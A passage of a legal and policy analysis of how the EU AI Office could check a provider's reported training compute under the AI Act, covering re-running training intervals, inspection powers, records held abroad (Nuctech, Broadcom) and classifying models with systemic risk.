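The model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the run took about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The same calculation works for a model trained with a million times more compute.

Neither the AI Act nor the implementing act defines source code, but there are good arguments for including the training code. The code that runs a finished model is often short and fairly standard, so a power limited to that code would achieve little. An evaluation under the compliance ground checks whether the provider has met its duties, which include documenting the training. Article 92(5) also requires the provider to supply "the information requested", which is broader than a login to the model.

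The argument against a broad reading is that Article 92(3) only covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A provider can say that training code is a tool for making the model and not part of it. It can add that the legislators wrote broader access into the Act where they wanted it, since Article 74(12) explicitly gives national authorities access to the training data of high-risk AI systems and Article 92 contains nothing similar. CCIA Europe's point that Article 78(2) limits authorities to "strictly necessary" data also favours a narrow reading.

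The broader reading seems better for code and configuration files, because Article 92(3) includes source code without limiting it to the code that runs the model. It seems weaker for training data. The Office can avoid much of this dispute by requesting configuration files under Article 91. Article 92 is still useful when the Office wants an expert to read the code where it is stored, with its history of changes, instead of a copy selected by the provider.

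A configuration file describes only what the developer intended. Engineers may stop a run early, extend it or restart it with different settings. A full checkpoint, which is a copy of everything needed to resume training, is better evidence because it usually includes a counter of the steps completed. But a provider willing to falsify a compute figure can also change that counter.

### Re-running parts of the training

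Researchers have looked for a check that does not depend on the provider's word. Their idea is to repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results match. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and the exact order of the data. The check then has four steps:

1. The developer gives the verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
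2. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint and trains it on the declared data with the declared settings.
4. The verifier compares the result with the next checkpoint that the developer saved.

If the developer had trained on twice as much data in that interval as it declared, repeating the declared training would produce different weights. Even if the declaration is accurate, the weights never match exactly on ordinary hardware, because rounding errors differ slightly from run to run. The verifier therefore accepts a small distance between the two results, relative to how far the weights moved during the interval.

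*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already described much of this procedure, and a related technique called proof of learning let developers prove that a model was theirs. Shavit adapted the idea for regulators, which made the problem harder. A company that stole a model wants to fake its training history cheaply, while a developer hiding a training run might be willing to spend as much on the deception as on the run itself. He left a provably secure method to later research.

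Choi and colleagues tested several ways a developer could cheat, using the small GPT-2 model and models of up to one billion parameters. The most important for compute is what they call data addition, where the developer trains on more data than it declares. In one experiment, they added 50% more data to one of the 18 intervals in a training run.

The test that used the least compute failed to detect the undeclared data. It relies on a model briefly memorizing data it has just trained on, so it can confirm that the developer used the declared data but cannot reveal data unknown to the verifier. Two other checks did detect the undeclared data. The weights had moved unusually far during the interval that included it, and when the researchers repeated the training, the result did not match the saved checkpoint. The less demanding tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, and repeating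 intervals takes additional compute.

Suppose a provider used 10^25 FLOP, reports 8 × 10^24, and divides the reported run into 1,000 intervals. If the provider hides as much compute as it declares in each false interval, a quarter of the intervals are false. If the AI Office repeated eight intervals chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.75^8) of finding at least one false interval. This would take 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or a little over a day on a cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3.

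The provider could instead hide all the extra training in a single interval. Eight random checks would then almost certainly miss it, but the weights would probably change so much in that interval that the Office would choose to check it. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals. This weakness would be minor for most models, but V4-Pro's pre-training compute is only 3% below the threshold.

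Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. Choi and colleagues fix the order of the data before training begins so that a developer cannot invent a false history that leads to the same weights. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data as it trains, so the order cannot be fixed in advance, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply. For V4-Pro, the compute in doubt is in post-training, much of which was reinforcement learning. A check of the final run also does not cover compute used elsewhere, such as to generate synthetic data that is mostly discarded.

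### Newer methods

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers controlled every source of randomness in training, including the order in which chips add up numbers. Anyone can repeat any training step on a single ordinary machine and get a result that is identical to the last bit. The check therefore no longer needs a matching cluster or the tolerance that a cheating developer could exploit. But it only works if the developer trained this way from the start, so the Office cannot apply it to other runs after they have finished.

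*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the amount of data to store. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes a combined hash, and a random number generated only then determines which intervals the verifier will check. The developer keeps what it stored for those intervals and deletes the rest. *OVIG* (2026) looks closer to the Office's position because the developer commits to its checkpoints only after training. But it assumes that a public description fixed the whole training plan beforehand, and commercial developers do not publish one.

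Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace the repeated training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out every training step correctly from proofs of a single property of the training. Proofs of every step could establish the amount of compute, but they require a great deal of computation themselves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the model reaches a certain performance, which lets it handle models with about a hundred times more parameters than earlier systems. The computation it requires does not depend on the number of training steps, which makes it practical, but for the same reason the proof contains no evidence of how many steps there were.

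### Whether Article 92 could require such a check

To repeat part of a training run, the Office would need checkpoints, the data for the chosen intervals, the training code and its settings, and suitable chips. The Office's legal position is different for each of these.

**Checkpoints.** The implementing act covers access to weights, and a checkpoint consists largely of weights saved earlier in training. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as the same model, which supports counting earlier checkpoints as part of that model. A provider could object that it never placed those versions on the market. The Commission has the better argument, but no court has ruled on this.

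The Office would do better to request the training data under Article 91. It needs only the data for the intervals it picks, which is under 1% of the total in the example above, so the request would be easier to defend as proportionate.

To repeat part of the training, the Office would have to find its own cluster, ideally with the same type of chip as the provider's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the provider could repeat an interval on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often, until the interval between them is small enough for the verifier to check. Article 92 does not clearly oblige a provider to do that. Employee-level access might in theory let the Commission's experts start a training job themselves, as an engineer at the company can, but this would stretch a power to access a model into a power to use a data centre.

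All of this material would raise confidentiality problems, since it includes most of what a developer wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The developer would load its files there, and the verifier would learn only whether the hashes and the repeated training match. The Office could offer this to a provider that objects to handing over its data, but someone would have to build the cluster first.

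The weakest point is that the material may no longer exist. Developers routinely save checkpoints during large runs, but one checkpoint can take up terabytes, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires a provider to keep them, record the order of its data, or send hashes during training. If the Office asks for checkpoints a year after release, even an honest provider may have deleted them to save storage, and a dishonest one has had time to prepare a false set.

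A provider could solve this by voluntarily sending hashes to the Office during training. The hashes take up almost no space and reveal nothing about the model. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP could attach the first ones to its notification, but one that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not be filing a notification.

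## Inspections and records held outside the EU

Hashes sent during training would help only with providers that agree to send them. When a company might tamper with its records, competition authorities arrive at its offices unannounced and copy the records. Articles 91 and 92 allow the AI Office to request information and evaluate models, but give it no right to enter premises.

Since July 2026, the new Article 75a of the AI Act has allowed the AI Office to carry out inspections, demand information by binding decision and order a company to preserve records (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Office may use these powers only to supervise certain AI systems, not models.

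| Power | Over a general-purpose model | Over an AI system supervised by the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, under Article 91 | Yes, by simple request or by decision |
| Get access to the product itself | Yes, under Article 92 | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes |
| Order the company to keep records | No | Yes |

### Whom the Office can inspect

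Article 75(1) puts two categories of AI systems under the Office's supervision. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another company in its corporate group, developed, such as ChatGPT. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems, along with some that would otherwise fall into the first category, such as AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

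The Office supervises the providers of these systems. It can act against a company using one of them only if that company is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Inspectors could therefore visit the Dublin office of a developer that runs its own chatbot, but not a bank in Munich that bought access to it. If a developer sells only its model and has no product of its own, it has no system in the first group, and Article 75a probably gives the Office no power to enter its premises.

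The Office cannot use Article 75a to question third parties either. Its inspection powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, and apply to "economic operators". For AI, that term includes providers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not companies that only rent out chips. By contrast, Article 67 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission request information from anyone in business who may reasonably know about a suspected infringement.

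### What inspectors can copy

Under Regulation 2019/1020, inspectors can arrive unannounced, enter any premises the company uses for its business, and gather evidence. They can demand documents and data about a product's technical aspects and its compliance with the law, in any format and wherever the company stores them, and copy them. They can also ask questions, because Article 75c provides for penalties against a company that gives incomplete or incorrect explanations during an inspection.

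Training data and source code are harder to get. The Office can demand them under Article 74(12) and (13), but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. For source code, the Office must also have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

In some member states, the Office needs a judge's permission to enter. The judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary or demand the Office's case file. The Office can also apply for permission as a precaution, which would be sensible if it expects to find evidence on staff members' phones. Mondaq's *Digital Dawn Raids* summarises a recent Court of Justice ruling that lets competition authorities seize business emails without prior judicial approval, but requires approval from a court or another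 independent authority for devices that employees own or also use privately. The stricter rule would cover an engineer's private messages about a second training cluster.

Article 75a(6)(b) would be useful in a compute dispute because it lets the Office order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess the company's compliance, which the Office cannot do under Article 91. But the Office may order preservation only as part of its work on AI systems, so it would have to explain why it needs, for example, a year-old training log to assess a chatbot.

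### Whether a chatbot inspection can yield evidence about the model

Inspectors might visit a developer's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine. Among the technical documents, they might find a budget that puts the underlying model's training compute at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, when the developer had reported 8.9 × 10^24. Article 75a(8) allows the Office to use what it collects in an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", and lawyers can read that phrase in two ways.

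On the broad reading, "this Regulation" means the whole AI Act, including the chapter on general-purpose models, so the Office could add the budget to its file on the model. The wording supports this reading, because the legislators could have copied the narrower phrase in Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, which limits the use of information in competition law to the purpose for which the Commission acquired it. The Office also enforces both parts of the Act, so it would not be passing the document to another authority.

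On the narrow reading, the Office can use the budget only to supervise the chatbot. Article 75a grants its powers for the tasks in Article 75(1), all of which concern AI systems. The Office must tell the company the subject matter and purpose of an inspection, which would mean little if it could then use the documents for a different case. Article 78(2) also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The legislators gave the Office no right to enter premises to investigate models, and the broad reading would largely give it one.

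The Court of Justice has dealt with similar finds in competition cases. In *Dow Benelux* (85/87, 1989), it held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for purposes other than the stated one, but could open a new inquiry to verify something it had found by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Commission had briefed its inspectors about a second suspicion that the inspection decision did not mention. The inspectors found documents about it, which led the Commission to order further inspections, and the Court annulled those.

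The broad reading fits the words of Article 75a(8) better, but relying on the budget alone would be risky. It would be safer for the Office to treat the budget as a lead and ask the provider for its compute estimates under Article 91. If the provider leaves out the budget, the Office will know that the answer is incomplete. The Office should not send inspectors to look at a chatbot when it really wants the job logs, since *Deutsche Bahn* suggests that a court could reject whatever they found.

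High-risk systems may provide a more direct route from December 2027, when the first postponed duties take effect. Under Annex IV of the Act, the technical documentation for these systems includes the computational resources used to develop and train them. If a developer builds recruitment software on its own model, inspectors could legitimately ask about compute. The developer might report only the small amount it used to adapt the model for recruitment. The Office could reply that training the model was part of developing the system, but the annex does not settle the point.

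### The territorial limit

All these inspections have to take place in the EU. Under international law, a state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927, and it also applies to EU officials. If EU inspectors demanded entry to a data centre in Malaysia, the operator could refuse, and the inspectors could not call on the Malaysian police to help.

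Other EU laws provide for visits by consent. Under Article 15 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission may inspect premises in a non-EU country if that country's government has been notified and does not object. In anti-dumping cases, Commission officials regularly check the accounts of foreign factories if the company agrees and the government, once notified, does not object. The AI Act has no equivalent provision for models. The Office could still ask a provider to invite it, and a provider that had truthfully reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP might agree in order to prove it.

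A visit after training would provide less evidence than one during it. Inspectors could count the chips in the data centre and compare the number with the provider's inventory, but by then the chips may be serving customers or training another model. The inspectors would need job logs and meter readings from the training period to learn what the chips were doing then.

Article 75a also mentions remote inspections. If officials in Brussels log in to a server in Texas with a password from the provider, they don't physically enter the United States. It's less clear whether they may access the server against the provider's will. If the provider opens the files itself because an EU decision requires it to, this looks more like an information request, and the EU courts have been more willing to let such requests extend outside the EU.

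### The Nuctech case

Nuctech, a Chinese maker of baggage and body scanners, has tested how far an order served in the EU reaches data held in another country. The Commission suspected that Nuctech had received foreign subsidies that distorted competition, and in April 2024 it spent four days inspecting Nuctech's subsidiaries in Warsaw and Rotterdam. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees. The subsidiaries answered that those employees were Chinese citizens and their email was on the parent company's servers in China.

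The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and make them available by 27 May. Two days after that deadline, the subsidiaries asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the inspection decision and suspend it in the meantime. They argued that international law did not allow the Commission to demand documents from China, and that the Foreign Subsidies Regulation covered only information the inspected company could itself access.

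Their other main argument was that the group would face EU penalties if it withheld the emails and possible criminal charges in China if it handed them over. They cited Chinese provisions on data security, personal information and state secrets. The law on state secrets carries up to seven years in prison.

The court's president refused to suspend the decision in the General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). His reasoning on jurisdiction had three steps:

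1. EU law applies to conduct outside the EU if that conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects inside it.
2. The Commission must therefore be able to request information from companies outside the EU to find out whether they have broken EU law.
3. Without that right, companies could obstruct an investigation by storing their data abroad.

He also found that the subsidiaries had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes from, for example, laptops connected to the Chinese servers. A company may choose where to keep its data, but it cannot use that choice to refuse access to the email its staff use for daily work in the EU.

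The argument from Chinese law failed mainly for lack of evidence. According to the order, disclosing the data would break the Chinese provisions the group had named only if the Chinese authorities had not given permission. The subsidiaries had not shown that any mailbox contained state secrets, or that anyone had asked for permission and been refused. They also had not suggested any other way to supply the information lawfully. The president added that EU law, not Chinese law, determines whether a Commission decision is valid, and that a company choosing to trade in the EU cannot in principle rely on another country's rules to avoid EU law.

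On 21 March 2025, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected an appeal by Nuctech's subsidiaries (C-720/24 P(R)). *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the subsidiaries had not shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm. The Vice-President treated Chinese fines as financial damage and the other possible penalties as uncertain or unproven. The appeal therefore failed on urgency, and the Court of Justice has not confirmed the reasoning on jurisdiction.

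The main case was still undecided in mid-June 2026, and no later judgment is publicly known. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus* (Crofts, 2026) reported that Nuctech defended its freedom to organise its own computer systems at a hearing on 14 April. The Commission's lawyers replied that companies active on the European market must follow its rules. The judges also asked whether Nuctech could challenge the later demands for data separately from the inspection decision.

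### China's order not to comply

On 15 May 2026, a month after the hearing, China's justice ministry classified the Commission's demands as unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. It prohibited every organisation and individual from complying with them or helping to carry them out, according to People's Daily's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* reports that this was the first use of regulations China had introduced in April. A Commission spokesperson called the requests "standard measures" consistent with the EU's international obligations.

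In 2024 the General Court's president noted that nobody had shown a refusal by the Chinese authorities, but Nuctech can now point to a prohibition that names its case. This may not help it in the EU courts, because the president also relied on the principle that a company trading in the EU accepts EU rules. Even if the Commission wins, it may not get the emails.

The Chinese order applies only to the Nuctech investigation, but the ministry could issue a similar one if the AI Office asked a developer in Hangzhou for job logs. Simmons & Simmons expect the dispute to affect other fields in which authorities investigate remotely, including AI law. Even without a new order, the developer may need permission under China's data security rules to send the logs to a foreign authority. The AI Office should then ask for proof that the developer applied for permission, because a developer that never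 applied has a much weaker excuse than one that was refused. It should also ask whether the developer can lawfully supply part of the information, such as totals for each phase of training.

### A closer precedent for information requests

*Nuctech* began with an inspection, but for models the AI Office will have to rely on information requests. The General Court considered an information request in an interim order of 3 August 2026 (T-280/26 R), in a case brought by Broadcom, an American technology company, and its Irish subsidiary VMware International. The Commission was investigating the licensing of VMware's software and had demanded documents within five weeks, including some stored outside the EU.

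Broadcom argued that the EU courts had never approved such a demand in a competition case. According to Blake Morgan's *The importance of obtaining legal advice from external counsel*, the court answered that a request for documents, even those held abroad, involves no coercion by Commission officials there. It also treated parent and subsidiary as one economic unit, so Broadcom's obligations would have been the same if the Commission had written only to the Irish company.

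Broadcom also claimed that the Commission needed the consent of the country where the documents were. Mondaq's *Broadcom/VMware* reports that the court found nothing in the cooperation agreements between the EU and the United States that limited the Commission's power to request the documents. Because Broadcom's licensing strategy was largely the same worldwide, the court considered even documents with no particular link to Europe likely to be relevant. Training records with no such link are also likely to be relevant, since a developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere.

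The court rejected Broadcom's claim that American law protected its correspondence with its in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a provider could not withhold its in-house lawyers' advice about the threshold. The ruling, like the Nuctech order, is provisional. Broadcom has appealed, and its separate action to annul the request is still pending.

### How far the two orders carry over to the AI Act

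The basic argument for jurisdiction should apply easily to the AI Office. In both cases, the court based the Commission's jurisdiction on the effects of a company's conduct on the EU market. Once the AI Office has shown that the model is on that market, it can rely on Article 2(1)(a) of the Act. Both orders therefore support the view that an Article 91 request covers records stored outside the EU.

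Competition law's rule that parent and subsidiary form one unit is harder to transfer to the AI Act. Competition law applies to an "undertaking", which can include a whole corporate group. The AI Act defines a provider as a single person or legal entity, and Article 91 addresses that provider. If the provider is the Californian parent, the Office cannot assume that a letter to its Dublin sales office is enough. Article 75(1) uses the word "undertaking" to cover companies of the same group and Article 91 does not, so the omission may have been deliberate. The Office should address its request to the company named in the technical documentation and send a copy to the Dublin office.

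Job logs also differ from the mailboxes in Nuctech, which the General Court's president stressed that staff used for their daily work in the EU. Engineers in California write and read the logs, and the Dublin staff may never have seen one. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) highlights the finding that there was no evidence Nuctech's subsidiaries lacked access. A company that can prove its systems lock the EU office out of the files would have a better argument against inspectors who demand them there. That argument would not help the parent, which has the files and is the provider.

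### Three kinds of foreign provider

How much the AI Office can access inside the EU depends largely on the provider's presence there. The table assumes that each provider trained its model abroad and runs its own chatbot in the EU.

| Provider's presence in the EU | Where the Office can send an Article 91 request | What inspectors of the chatbot might find in the EU | Where the training records are likely to be |
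|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary | To the provider abroad, or to its representative | Office files, and foreign files that staff can open | With the parent and its cloud company |
| Only an authorised representative | To the representative, to the provider, or to both | Probably nothing, if the representative acts only for the model | With the provider and its cloud company |
| Neither | To the provider abroad | Nothing | With the provider and its cloud company |

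**A provider with an EU subsidiary** is the easiest to reach. If a Californian developer has 200 staff in Dublin and the Office has grounds to inspect its chatbot, inspectors can enter the Dublin premises and ask staff to open files on American servers. *Nuctech* suggests that staff cannot refuse simply because the files are in the United States. The inspectors would be more likely to find sales records and safety documents than job logs, but a research team in Dublin might have access to the same training dashboard as its colleagues in California. The Office would still have to send an Article 91 request to examine the model's compute, though having a subsidiary with assets and staff in the EU makes it harder for the parent to ignore the request.

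**A provider whose only EU presence is a representative** gives inspectors very little to examine. If a developer in Hangzhou appoints a small compliance firm in Dublin, the firm will have the technical documentation and some correspondence. It is not part of the developer's group and may be unable to log in to the developer's computers. The *Nuctech* case would help the Office only if the firm could open the training records. Under Article 54, the firm must at least ask the developer for the logs.

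It is also doubtful that inspectors could enter the firm's office. Regulation 2019/1020 covers representatives, but Article 75(1) of the AI Act limits the Office's role to the providers of certain AI systems and companies in their group, and this firm represents the provider of a model. It would be simpler for the Office to send the firm a reasoned request under Article 54 and keep a dated copy of what it supplies. If the developer later reports a different chip count, the Office can compare the two.

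**A provider with neither an EU office nor a representative** may be an open-source developer exempt from appointing a representative, or a company that ignores the duty to appoint one. The Office can still write to the provider abroad, for example in Singapore, and on the reasoning in the Broadcom order the request is lawful even if every document is outside the EU. But there is no EU office to inspect and no one in the EU who has to reply. If the provider doesn't answer, the Office has only public information and what others are willing to tell it.

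### Cloud companies with EU branches

A cloud company that does have offices in the EU may hold the best evidence that a compute figure is understated. If the Singapore company rented its Malaysian chips from an American cloud company with a branch in Frankfurt, an accountant at that branch might be able to access the bill for all 7.5 million chip-hours.

*Nuctech* removes only the objection that the data is abroad, because the data is accessible from an EU office. Nuctech's subsidiaries were themselves under inspection, and the Foreign Subsidies Regulation required them to submit. The cloud company, however, is not the provider of the Singapore company's model, and neither Article 91 nor Article 75a requires it to hand over a customer's bill.

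A large cloud company may also have its own models and chatbot, which the Office supervises. The Office could inspect that chatbot, but searching for another developer's invoices would go beyond the purpose of the inspection. Article 75a(8) concerns how the Office uses information after collecting it, so even on the broad reading, the Office would need a lawful reason to collect the invoices.

Inspectors may enter premises in the EU that the provider "uses" for its business, which could include a data centre. If a developer keeps its own servers in a rented room in Frankfurt, that room probably qualifies. If it only buys computing time over the internet, the cloud company could argue that the customer uses a service, not a building. Even with access, inspectors would find nothing about a training run abroad in the Frankfurt servers' logs, because those servers would mostly be answering users'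 questions.

Going through the customer is more practical. Cloud companies usually let customers download their own usage reports, so the Singapore company can get its bill for the Malaysian chips without anyone visiting Malaysia. The Office can request it under Article 91. It could also ask the company to download the bill during a video call while an official watches, which would leave less opportunity to edit the file. The company would have to agree, since Article 91 does not mention supervised downloads.

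The provider can also authorise the cloud company to send the report directly to the Office. American law would probably not prevent this, because the Stored Communications Act mainly protects the content that customers store, and a count of chip-hours is not content. The cloud company's contract may forbid disclosure, but the provider, as the customer, can waive that. Refusing permission would not necessarily breach the AI Act, but it would give the Office reason to ask for more detail.

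A provider that split its training between two cloud companies might name only one. The Office could look for signs of the other in job logs or published accounts.

### Information from foreign regulators

Another government may already hold some of the evidence. For a data centre in Malaysia, for example, the US Commerce Department may know how many advanced chips a company sent there, because it licenses their export. A Malaysian authority may have approved the data centre's electricity connection. Such records would not show what the chips computed, but they could reveal that a company's inventory lists 5,000 chips when the hall holds 20,000.

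Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must already have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article cannot oblige a foreign regulator to take part.

The Act does not list any such arrangements. The cooperation agreements between the EU and the United States that came up in the Broadcom case cover competition, so the AI Office could not simply use them to exchange compute records. In November 2024, the Commission signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore that provides for information exchange and joint testing. A general promise to cooperate may not meet the confidentiality condition, and Singapore would need to have the training records before it could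 share them.

The phrase "regulatory authorities" may also exclude some of the foreign bodies that know most about advanced models. These are often government testing institutes, and some of them do not regulate anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models but cannot fine a developer. The Commission could argue that the term includes public bodies that help carry out regulation, but a provider could object if the Office sent the provider's job logs to an institute with no regulatory role.

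A fuller arrangement could resemble the EU's competition agreement with Switzerland, in force since 2014, which lets the two competition authorities exchange evidence from their investigations, subject to limits on how the recipient uses it. A similar agreement on AI would be most useful with the countries where developers train their largest models. China's order in the Nuctech case makes an agreement with China unlikely for now. An agreement with the United States would cover compute records only if a US regulator had the power to collect them.

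## Classifying a model when its compute stays in dispute

The AI Office may never obtain the job logs for a model trained abroad. The Commission can still put the model in the strictest category, because Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act also let it rely on what the model can do and how many people use it. The burden of proof changes from one step of the procedure to the next.

### The presumption and the fact behind it

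Under Article 51(1), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a model has systemic risk if it (a) has high-impact capabilities or (b) is found by the Commission to have equivalent capabilities or impact. Point (a) requires no Commission decision, so the provider owes the additional duties from the day the model meets it.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold gives the Commission a quicker way to establish point (a). If a provider admits to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can presume high-impact capabilities without running benchmarks. If the provider insists on 6 × 10^24, the Commission has to prove that the model reached the threshold before the presumption applies. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of rebutting the presumption on the provider, but only for models that have reached the threshold.

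The Act sets no standard of proof. In merger cases, the Court of Justice accepts a conclusion that is more likely than not to be right (*CK Telecoms*, C-376/20 P, 2023). When the Commission fines a company for an infringement, the company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. The merger standard seems the better comparison because classification is not a penalty, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

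| Step | Who must prove what | When the additional duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption, Article 51(2) | The Commission, if the provider denies it: compute above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition |
| Contesting the classification, Article 52(2) | The provider: no systemic risk despite the compute | They continue while the Commission decides |
| Designation after a failure to notify, Article 52(1) | The Commission: the model met the condition and the provider did not notify it | When the model met the condition |
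| Designation under Annex XIII, Article 52(4) | The Commission: capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | When the provider learns of the decision |
| Reassessment, Article 52(5) | The provider: new reasons since the designation | They continue unless the Commission changes its mind |

### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects providers to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises them to add the number of parameters and training examples. A provider that contests the classification therefore has a reason to disclose both inputs to the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, which estimates training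 compute.

A provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, uses the same word for a similar presumption. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried to rebut that presumption and lost in the General Court in 2024 (T-1077/23). Safety measures do not help a provider because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs filters to prevent harm still presents the risk.

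Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and gives it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the additional duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the provider's information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A provider that gained an exemption by reporting 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore lose it if the true figure turned out to be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

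Many more providers may soon be able to contest their classification. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this. The standard for "most advanced" rises with the frontier, while the threshold has not changed. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is well behind the leaders may therefore do better to report that figure and contest the classification than to underreport it as 9 × 10^24.

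### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative under Article 52(4), using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria do not depend on the provider's logs.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Possible evidence without the job logs |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Published weights, or access under Article 92 |
| Quality or size of the dataset | The provider's technical report |
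| Training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy of training | Outside estimates, invoices, published budgets |
| Types of input and output | Use of the product |
| Benchmarks, autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | The Office's own tests |
| Reach in the EU market | Customer numbers, on request under Article 91 |
| Number of registered end-users | Published or requested user numbers |

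The compute criterion allows for estimates, so the Commission does not need a single figure. It could write that compute was probably between 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and base its decision mainly on test results. The Commission must take all the criteria into account, but the annex does not weight them or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment.

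The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A company that sells API access knows how many such users it has and must supply the number on request. A developer that only publishes weights may have no registered users, even if thousands of European firms have downloaded the model.

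It is debatable whether wide reach alone is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that a popular model with moderate capabilities could qualify. A provider would answer that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so popularity alone cannot create it. The Commission would have a stronger case with evidence of both wide reach and high-impact capabilities.

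The provider could also object that its model is a year behind the frontier. Recital 111 supports the Commission against this objection, because it compares a candidate for designation with models "captured by the set threshold", not with the best current model. On that reading, it is enough that the model performs like others trained with a little over 10^25 FLOP. However, Article 3(64) supports the provider, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and unlike the recital, it is binding.

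A designated provider must wait six months before asking for reassessment, and another six months after each refusal. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Job logs that the provider already had at the time are unlikely to qualify. The provider could also challenge the designation in court within two months, but the EU courts generally judge a decision on the information the Commission had when it took it. A provider that withholds its logs during the procedure therefore risks being unable to use them later, which partly makes up for the lack of a "facts available" rule in Article 91.

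### No known designation so far

Since August 2025, Article 52(6) of the AI Act has required the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list appears to be public. No designation under the Act is publicly known either. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as a very large online search engine. That decision relied on OpenAI's own user figures, about 159 million a month for the search function, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026).

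The missing list makes outside checks harder. A researcher who estimates a model's compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP cannot look up whether the provider has notified the model, so cannot tell whether there is anything to report.

### The scientific panel's alert

Under Article 90(1), the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model (a) poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level or (b) meets the conditions of Article 51. Point (b) therefore suits a dispute about compute. The panel must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

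*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the scientific panel's procedures. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Members can start work on an alert themselves, but the regulation provides for payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. To have the Commission request information from a provider, a member in charge of a panel task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the Office can refuse on grounds of necessity, proportionality or confidentiality. The panel can also gather evidence at hearings, which at least three members must ask for. A hearing could include people who estimate compute for a living, though its conclusions would be public.

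Once the Commission has received an alert and informed the European AI Board, Article 90(2) allows it to use its powers over model providers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". However, Article 92(1)(b), the ground for investigating models with systemic risk, mentions only alerts under Article 90(1)(a).

The Office could argue that Article 90(2) is a sufficient basis for an evaluation, because an alert under Article 90(1)(b) would otherwise achieve little. The provider would reply that each power has its own conditions. The Office can avoid this dispute by using the compliance ground in Article 92(1)(a).

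Article 52(4) has the same gap, because it mentions only alerts under point (a). The gap matters less here, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and treat a point (b) alert as part of its evidence.

### What outside estimates are worth

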